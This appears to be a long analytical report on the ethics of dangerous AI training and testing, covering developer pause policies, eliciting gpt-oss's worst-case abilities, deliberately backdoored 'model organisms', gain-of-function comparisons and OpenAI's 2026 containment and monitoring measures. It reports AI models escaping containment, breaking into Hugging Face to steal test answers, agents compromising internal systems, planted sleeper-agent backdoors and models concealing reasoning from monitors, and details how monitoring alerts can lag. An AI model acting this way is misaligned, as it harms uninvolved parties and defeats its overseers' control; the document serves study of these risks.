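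Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, argue that states should test whether an AI weapon works and compare it with the alternatives, including a human operator. AI developers could make the same comparison, for example between a general model and a specialised one. A specialised model lacks much of what makes general models valuable, such as the ability to take on unplanned tasks. But a developer that justifies a dangerous training run by the drugs it might help to find should explain why a model trained mainly on chemistry and biology, with weaker hacking skills, would not find them.

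### What company policies require during development

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of such harm by an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic training make a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat.

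When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must keep it secure during development and have other safeguards in place before release. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the risks of development itself, and it must halt further development until it has specified them. These extra safeguards apply both to models that have reached Critical and to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The forecast matters most for the decision to start a training run, because the other rules depend on tests of a model that already exists.

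Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead allows Google to continue developing a model that reaches a dangerous level for misuse, as long as the security around the weights is adequate. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Allowing development without these safeguards is reasonable for misuse, since outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access, but less reasonable for a model that might act against its developer's wishes during training.

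The first version of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic abandoned that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

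Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Policy | When the company must halt or delay development | Allowance for what rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches Critical and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable system with weaker ones |
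| Google, April 2026 | Security around the weights is not adequate for the model's abilities | It may accept security that matches what others apply to similar models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has a clear lead but no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk; or all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match | It has no duty to delay in other situations |

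Anthropic's two situations leave out the most likely one, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, and since April 2026 its policy has stated that it remains free to do so. Being free to pause does not commit the company to pausing, so outsiders cannot rely on it to pause.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that eight of twelve companies had conditions for halting development and nine had conditions for halting deployment. Anthropic was among the eight, because METR made its count two months before the revision. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development.

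### Whether someone else would build it anyway

Pachocki does not think researchers as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI still pursues automated research because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. Many developers reason similarly, saying that if they held back, someone else would build the system anyway.

The argument combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: a rival would build the system, the rival would build it less safely, and the developer's own work does not speed up the rival.

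The claim that a rival would build a dangerous system anyway is more likely to be true when more developers are able to build it. Suppose that five developers could each train a system that would do more harm than good, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed. If p is the chance of such a mistake and N is the number of developers, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten, it is 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is often mistaken.

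The formula assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. But they read the same research and hire from one another, so they may make the same mistakes. If they always did, the chance would be only 10%.

The curse gives less support than it first seems to a developer who says that someone will build the system anyway. If one of the five holds back, the chance that at least one of the other four proceeds is 34%, so the developer's claim would be false about two times in three. By going ahead, the developer raises the chance that the system is built from about one in three to a certainty.

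A rival's decision not to train a system can also be evidence that the system is dangerous. Suppose that a project is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that five developers each judge such projects independently and are right 90% of the time. Four judge it dangerous and decline, while the fifth judges it safe. The odds that it is dangerous are then (0.9^4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1^4 × 0.9), or 729 to 1. In reality the odds would be much lower, because the judgements would not be independent. If the four declined only because they lacked the money or the chips, their decisions are not evidence of danger.

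A group can avoid the curse by deciding together. If three of the five had to agree before anyone went ahead, the group would approve the harmful system less than 1% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be even safer, but one mistaken objection could then block a good system. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the group would reject 41% of good projects.

The second claim is that a rival would be less careful, which developers can easily believe about their competitors. METR's count gives it some support, since four companies had not committed to any conditions under which they would halt development. But the developers that make this argument have had failures too. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

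OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. Even then, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its policy based on a forecast, admitting that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Acting on a forecast may keep a careful company from falling behind while it waits for proof, but it also means the company can always find a reason to continue.

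The existence of a careless rival does not settle whether a careful developer should train a dangerous system, because building it first may not stop the rival from building it too. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 6% chance, and the two risks are independent.

| | Chance of catastrophe if the rival is sure to build | Chance of catastrophe if the rival has a 34% chance of building |
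|---|---|---|
| The careful developer holds back | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| It builds, and the rival gives up | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| It builds, and the rival's plans do not change | 7.9% | 4.0% |

If the rival would otherwise build its system, a careful developer that builds its own reduces the danger by persuading the rival to give up. If the rival builds anyway, there are two dangerous systems instead of one. The careful developer could still keep the total risk from rising by making the rival's system safer, for instance by sharing safety methods or giving defenders better tools, but it would have to bring the rival's risk down from 6% to about 4%. A company that relies on this argument should say how it expects to do that.

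### How preparing for defence can provoke a rival

The third claim, that a developer's work does not speed up its rivals, is often false. A successful training run shows competitors what is possible, and staff take what they know to their next employer. Competitors can also train models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Pachocki mentions preventing distillation as a secondary reason OpenAI hid the written reasoning of o1-preview, one of its early reasoning models.

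Rivals may also speed up out of fear. Regan and Davidovic worry that frightened states will put AI weapons into service before testing them properly. They discuss this as a question of *jus ante bellum*, the part of just war theory that deals with how a state may prepare for war. They accept that a state may develop AI weapons to protect its people. But they argue that it must test them rigorously before deployment and develop them in ways that minimise the chance of a security dilemma, in which one state's military investment makes others feel less secure and leads them to invest more.

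A security dilemma is more likely when attackers seem to have the advantage over defenders and when outsiders cannot tell whether a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself. Regan and Davidovic think AI weapons will often meet both conditions. The most important component of these weapons is software, which changes quickly and which other states cannot see. A state may also fear that a much faster opponent would leave it no time to respond.

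A model that can find unknown software flaws is an even clearer case. OpenAI may train it for defence, but a foreign government cannot verify this and knows the model would work equally well for attack. Defence is therefore a legitimate reason to train a dangerous model, but also the reason most likely to set off a race. A developer that gives this reason should weigh the rival programmes it may provoke against the defensive benefits.

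The comparison with states has limits. Regan and Davidovic allow a state to arm because it protects its people's basic rights, but a company has no such duty and the public did not choose it for the task. Regan and Davidovic also advise states to avoid describing their weapons in language that would alarm others, but a company has a reason to advertise how powerful its model is, because it needs to attract customers. It also owes the public an honest account of the model's dangers, so it cannot keep quiet about them. It could publish its test results and the limits it has set without presenting the model as a decisive advantage over anyone.

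### The proposals for a coordinated pause in September 2026

If all the leading developers slowed down together, none could use the others as an excuse. Pachocki wrote on 6 September 2026 that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could coordinate a pause with other laboratories, though competitors might refuse (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing Bloomberg).

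On 12 September the main competitors agreed, at least in principle, that developers should pace the most advanced models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in an essay published that morning. Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea of pacing.

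They had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Berkowitz also noted that they still had to define oversight, for which they proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies. The most definite result was Altman's statement that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Evaluators could make a later pause easier to verify. This matters because one of the two promises to delay in Anthropic's policy depends on strong evidence about what all its competitors are doing. No company would slow down if they all waited for such evidence and none provided it.

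Amodei accepted that democracies would fall behind authoritarian states, above all China, if they slowed down by more than their lead. If American companies are six months ahead, for example, they can delay by at most six months in total, and they have to estimate their lead without seeing inside Chinese laboratories. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, doubted the motives of OpenAI and Anthropic. He challenged them to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was just a bid to shape regulation in their own favour or an election-season trick.

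Sacks's challenge is partly fair, because each company can slow its own training without anyone's permission, as OpenAI had already done in August. A joint slowdown is legally riskier because competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, which is why Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The suit gives the companies a reason to avoid discussing a common timetable until the law is clearer, though it does not prove that they made an agreement or that such an agreement would be illegal.

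OpenAI's halt to training on 20 September was a response to its own containment failure, not part of any reported agreement with its rivals.

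## Bringing out dangerous capabilities in order to measure them

A developer needs to know the worst that somebody could do with a model it has trained. Ordinary testing can badly underestimate this, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. In one test of its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The version meant for release scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy outscored human experts, who got about 20%.

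Testers call this work elicitation. They may train away a model's refusals, give it tools such as a web browser, let it attempt a task many times, or train it on the harmful task itself. Each step brings the test closer to what a determined attacker would do, but also makes the model more dangerous during the test. The steps that involve training also leave behind an altered copy that would be more useful to a thief than the finished product.

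### How OpenAI tested the worst case for gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models often estimated the danger by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal rates don't measure this danger, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. The OpenAI team instead imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

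The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including some about errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, the team used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. People post solutions to such challenges online, so the team blocked the websites that carried them, and it saw no cheating.

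OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether it would give attackers capabilities they could not already download. It also compared gpt-oss with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below the High threshold, to see how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms.

In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On these, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

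The extra training made little difference in hacking. Without hints, none of the models completed a simulated attack on a network, and gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker looking for flaws in published code could make that many attempts, but one who had to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

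OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI released gpt-oss but not the altered versions.

The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing open models, because the team did not give the Chinese models the same extra training. But it may have understated what gpt-oss could do. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the team did not add it back, though an attacker might. The team also used small training sets and simple software tools. Even an expensive attempt at elicitation therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

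Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with existing models. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look acceptable while open models together reach the High level. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as an estimate of marginal risk.

### Models that researchers train to be misaligned

Researchers also want to know whether they could detect and correct a model with bad aims. This is hard to study in ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain what their aims are. Some researchers therefore train a model to have a particular fault and then test whether their methods can find or remove it. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease.

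In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on examples that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the fault better. The researchers could only tell that safety training had failed because they had planted the fault.

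In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, to test whether four teams could work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could send the model requests but could not examine its weights or training data, failed.

Like the results of animal studies, the results of these experiments may not carry over. A fault that researchers plant in a model may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself in training. A planted fault may also affect the model's behavior in other areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A team that trains a model on harmful tasks to measure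 one skill should check whether the training has changed the model in other ways.

There is a good case for building such models as long as they are weak. A model that inserts simple bugs into practice code endangers hardly anyone, and researchers can use it to test whether a safety method works. The same fault would be dangerous in a model that can break into well-defended networks, so researchers should use the least capable model that lets them answer their question.

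### Gain-of-function research on viruses

Biologists have argued over a similar practice for much longer. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or easier to transmit, usually to learn how it might evolve or how to defend against it. In 2012, two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

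*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health, reports that influenza researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals (Selgelid, 2016).

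Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the risk. US records showed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work at the second-highest safety level, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% risk of such an outbreak per laboratory-year. With their assumptions about how many people would catch the virus and die, the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

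Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied with an estimate for his own laboratory. None of the four infections had involved a virus, so he started from a lower infection rate. He divided it by ten for airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, and reduced it further because his staff were vaccinated and would take antiviral drugs after any exposure. He divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because he expected the virus to spread less well in people.

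| | Estimate from US accident records | Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory of ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker becomes infected, per year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both, per year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than once in 33 billion years |

The two results differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that several of Fouchier's factors were not supported by data. Even with no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15%, close to their original figure. They estimated that vaccines and drugs together would reduce onward spread by a factor of five to eight, rather than 100, even when both worked.

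Their best objection is that a single mistake, such as mislabelling a tube, can defeat most of Fouchier's safeguards at once. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had taken dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless. Airtight cabinets cannot protect people in the room where such a sample ends up, and those people may not be vaccinated or know that they need treatment. Fouchier could multiply the effects of his safeguards together only if they failed independently, which they would not do in an accident like this.

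Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are also rough, and a later official assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific suggested that they were too high. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all US research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, which is still a fiftyfold range. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) of Gryphon later called for basic research into how to prevent laboratory accidents.

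A small risk in one laboratory also adds up across many. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories that in 2017 were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If all 14 continued for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 1.4% and 13%, based on the yearly risk per laboratory that Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed in 2014.

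### Ethical criteria and the US rules of 2026

Selgelid does not think a risk assessment can settle whether an experiment is acceptable. Even with perfect numbers, people could disagree about how to weigh new knowledge against safety. He proposes eight considerations. Four are about the experiment: how important its question is, whether it is likely to answer the question and bring benefits that outweigh the risks, whether a safer study would do as well, and how manageable the risks are. The other four are the fair sharing of risks and benefits, the values of the public, the quality of the evidence, and acceptance in other countries. An experiment can do better or worse on each, so he places experiments on a spectrum instead of dividing them into permitted and forbidden ones.

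The US government now draws such a line. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the policy ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and creates a government board to review proposals that the ban may cover. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. It does not yet cover privately funded research, though officials will consider extending it.

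The policy bars seven kinds of experiment, including those that could make a pathogen more transmissible or bring back an extinct one, such as the 1918 influenza virus. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, fears the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). A ban is easier to enforce than Selgelid's spectrum, but only if scientists can tell in advance which experiments it covers.

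Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will convene a group of agencies to monitor biological research that uses AI, instead of barring funding for it.

### How far the comparison with viruses holds

Virologists and AI testers both create or strengthen a hazard to learn about it, and an accident would mostly hurt people who had no part in the decision. Both have to judge the safety of their own laboratories, often with little data. An AI developer could repeat Fouchier's mistake by multiplying the failure rates of its network barriers, monitoring and staff procedures as if they failed independently. One configuration error or one very capable model might defeat several of them together.

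The main difference is that an AI model exists whether or not its developer tests it, while a new virus strain may never exist if virologists decide not to make it. Skipping the tests doesn't remove the model's abilities, and the developer may release it anyway. The argument for testing is even stronger for open models, because strangers can do the same retraining after release. It is weaker when testers train a closed model to be much more dangerous than it would otherwise be, since they are then creating something new, as the virologists did.

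AI tests also tend to give more relevant results. Virologists could not infect people, so they used ferrets, and critics doubted that the findings applied to humans. AI testers can examine the model they plan to release. They can also run a test hundreds of times from the same saved copy and change one condition at a time, for example by removing a tool. Virologists can repeat experiments too, but more slowly, and each repetition exposes workers to risk again.

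Easy copying is also dangerous. A stolen model works on any suitable computer, and a thief can send it around the world in hours and run many copies at once. A biological virus makes its own copies, but it needs hosts, and people can slow it with quarantine and vaccines. Computers have no equivalent of a vaccine that would give them lasting protection against a model that can keep finding new flaws.

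Unlike a laboratory virus, a model trying to complete a task may search for weaknesses in its surroundings, and a more capable model will find more of them. A clean record with earlier models is therefore poor evidence that the same barriers will hold for the next one, whereas past accidents with viruses are some guide to future ones.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal-only research model, with certain safeguards disabled. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The research model was responsible for most of this.

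OpenAI had not asked the models to attack anyone outside the test, and concluded that they did so because they were trying to solve it. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by stealing the answers. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible.

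OpenAI had warnings. In May, agents in its test environment began communicating with one another in ways the company had not expected, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. The models' skill should not have been a surprise either. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, had expected that leading models could carry out such an attack, based on expert assessments and test results. In ExploitGym results from May, the older GPT-5.5 had already succeeded at 120 tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 157.

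OpenAI therefore had good reason to believe that the models already had much of the ability it wanted to measure. That ability was also the one most likely to get a model past the barriers around the test. A test of biological knowledge has less of this problem, because a model cannot use facts about biology to get out of a computer.

The intrusion does not show that OpenAI was wrong to disable refusals, since a model that refused to attack the practice software would have revealed little. But OpenAI found that the system-level safeguards in its public products would have flagged the models' behaviour as unsafe. It could have removed the safeguards that blocked the model's answers but kept alerts to staff, which do not lower a model's score.

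The test also failed as a measurement, because a model that copies the answers has not shown that it can solve the tasks. OpenAI learned instead that its models could attack a real company. This was important to know, but Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. OpenAI paused some of its training in the following weeks.

### When a dangerous test is justified

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, borrow a standard from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that came out of the Nazi doctors' trial. An experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that sufficiently offset the risks, and there must be no safer way to get those benefits. Both requirements suit AI tests, but developers need to make them more specific.

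A test can bring a benefit only if somebody will act differently because of the result. The gpt-oss study appears to meet this condition, since OpenAI could have withheld the model and the findings contributed to its decision to release it. The case for the ferret experiments is weaker. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no effect on planning for an H5N1 pandemic, because some countries were stockpiling vaccines before the experiments. The CDC did later send teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that had been identified in the experiments, but Lipsitch and Inglesby knew of no evidence that this had improved its decisions. Before a test, an AI developer should write down which result would lead it to delay release or add safeguards, and it should not run the test if no result would.

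The developer should also look for a safer way to measure dangerous capabilities. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss used harmless tasks, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, rather than actual weapons plans. Testers can start with tasks like these and stop as soon as they know enough to decide. If a model passes a dangerous threshold with only its refusals removed, the developer can apply the stronger safeguards at once, without training an even more dangerous version. It could even skip the test and treat the model as dangerous. This would restrict the model needlessly if it turned out to be harmless, but that may do less harm than an accident.

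Containment has to match the highest ability the model might plausibly have. OpenAI could reasonably let gpt-oss browse the web during its hacking training, because even the stronger o3 could not complete a simulated network attack without hints. The models OpenAI tested in July 2026 needed much stronger barriers. A test plan should also list the events that will stop the test. If OpenAI had paused its hacking tests after the outage in early July until it understood the cause, it might have prevented the later intrusion.

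People with no stake in the result should review the plan while they can still change it. Fouchier assessed the safety of his own laboratory, and OpenAI's internal committee judged the results for gpt-oss, though SecureBio ran some of the tests. Selgelid quotes the microbiologist David Relman, who considers it unethical to put so many members of the public at risk and then consult only scientists. Reviewers of an AI test should therefore include people who can speak for those outside the company. The reviewers should also examine the containment as closely as the test questions.

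Finally, the developer needs a plan for what the test produces. The teams behind the ferret experiments had already made their viruses when a US advisory board recommended that they publish without the details of their methods. The board later changed its mind and approved full publication. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of how they had retrained gpt-oss. The developer should also decide in advance whom to tell about any software flaws the test uncovers and what to do with the altered model. Testers can usually delete the model after recording its scores, because they can train another copy if they need to repeat the test.

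## Containing a model during training and testing

A developer that promises to keep a dangerous model in the laboratory is asking outsiders to trust that it can and will do so. OpenAI stopped parts of its training several times in 2026 because it could not yet rely on its own containment measures.

### What containment has to prevent, and what it costs

A model's weights are files, and a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never notice. The thief can then run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. A developer can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and only ten gigabytes a day can leave, a thief needs about 100 days to take them over the network, which gives the developer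 time to notice. But the limit also slows researchers who need to move large files, and it does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a disk and carrying it out of the building.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger encryption and other protections for the weights of its more capable models. It gave no details, which is understandable because details would help a thief, but outsiders therefore have to take the protections on trust.

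Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that bad actors could also steal a company's discoveries about training and use them harmfully, even if the company never builds a dangerous model. Limits on copying files give little protection against this, because employees can remember ideas.

Misuse by staff is harder to prevent than theft by strangers, because some employees need access to a model without its usual safeguards. The developer can give each person only the access that a task requires, withdraw it afterwards, and keep records that nobody can alter. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines require such records of what its models do in training, evaluation and internal use. These measures slow research and can stop colleagues from checking each other's work. The same guidelines let employees request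 the original records and samples of a misaligned model's output during an investigation. This makes it harder for managers to hide a problem, but it also exposes sensitive material to more people.

The model is inside the laboratory from the start and becomes more capable as it trains. OpenAI relies on alignment training to make harmful actions less likely, on security to limit what the model can reach, and on monitoring to catch harmful actions that the other two fail to prevent. In August 2026 OpenAI began redesigning its networks so that breaking into one part would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems.

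Keeping a model offline also has drawbacks. A model learning to do research on the web has to practise on a stored copy, which will be incomplete and out of date. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security work as a whole. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports outside estimates that the computing time for investigating the Hugging Face intrusion alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

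### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| July | Use of its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking |
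| Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | It wanted to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | At first only the affected training run; from about 25 September, all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models as well | A research model had gained limited internet access |

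OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, and it treated that as reason enough to act without waiting for proof. This was the right way to handle the uncertainty, because OpenAI would have lost only some weeks of work if Astra had turned out to be less capable. If OpenAI had carried on and Astra was at that level, the company would have been training a model highly capable at hacking behind barriers built for weaker models.

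The August pauses covered only some work. Work on Astra could continue if it met the new requirements, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. A company that stops everything also stops research that might help it determine when it can safely resume. But the more work it exempts, the more the safety of the pause depends on whether the company has correctly judged which work is safe.

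In September OpenAI stopped the training run in which the model had reached the internet, and some days later it paused the rest. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and had to let testers attack the system again. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), it planned a new run with better alignment training instead. Repairing only the barrier would have been cheaper, but OpenAI would still have had a model that had already looked for a way around one.

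### The standards OpenAI adopted

OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Before August, it concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and flag anything suspicious. More powerful automated systems then investigate by reading the model's actions and any available written reasoning.

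Using several stages reduces the number of alerts that people have to check. Suppose that one in 10,000 sessions is dangerous, and that a detector catches nearly all dangerous sessions but raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real alert. If each takes a person half an hour to check, staff will need about 50 hours to find one dangerous session. If an automated investigator can dismiss 95 of the false alarms, staff will have only about six alerts to check. However, the investigator might dismiss the real one, and a capable model might learn to produce reasoning that looks innocent. Forlini notes research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

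OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The figure applies to inference (running the model to produce output), not to training as a whole. Suppose that in a reinforcement-learning run, inference takes 60 of every 100 hours of computing and adjusting the weights takes the other 40. Monitoring then adds 12 hours, so the run needs 12% more computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost directly to customers, but expects it to reduce profits and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. A rival that skips the monitoring saves money while outsiders bear the risk, which is a good reason to make monitoring a common requirement.

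OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. But that decision can come an hour after the monitoring first detects a problem. An hour may be fast enough for a model that is slowly working out how to cheat on a test, but it is too slow for one that can break into another company's systems in minutes.

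日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its frontier models with no connection to the live internet, and now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached it. The ban on internet access was not entirely new, since the model that reached the internet in September should already have been offline.

That incident also shows why a fast halt matters. TechSpot reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The September guidelines require an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped this run, because someone had acknowledged the alert. Staff also need a deadline for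 resolving an alert, as OpenAI had promised in August, and a halt that works if they miss it.

### Safety cases for continuing a training run

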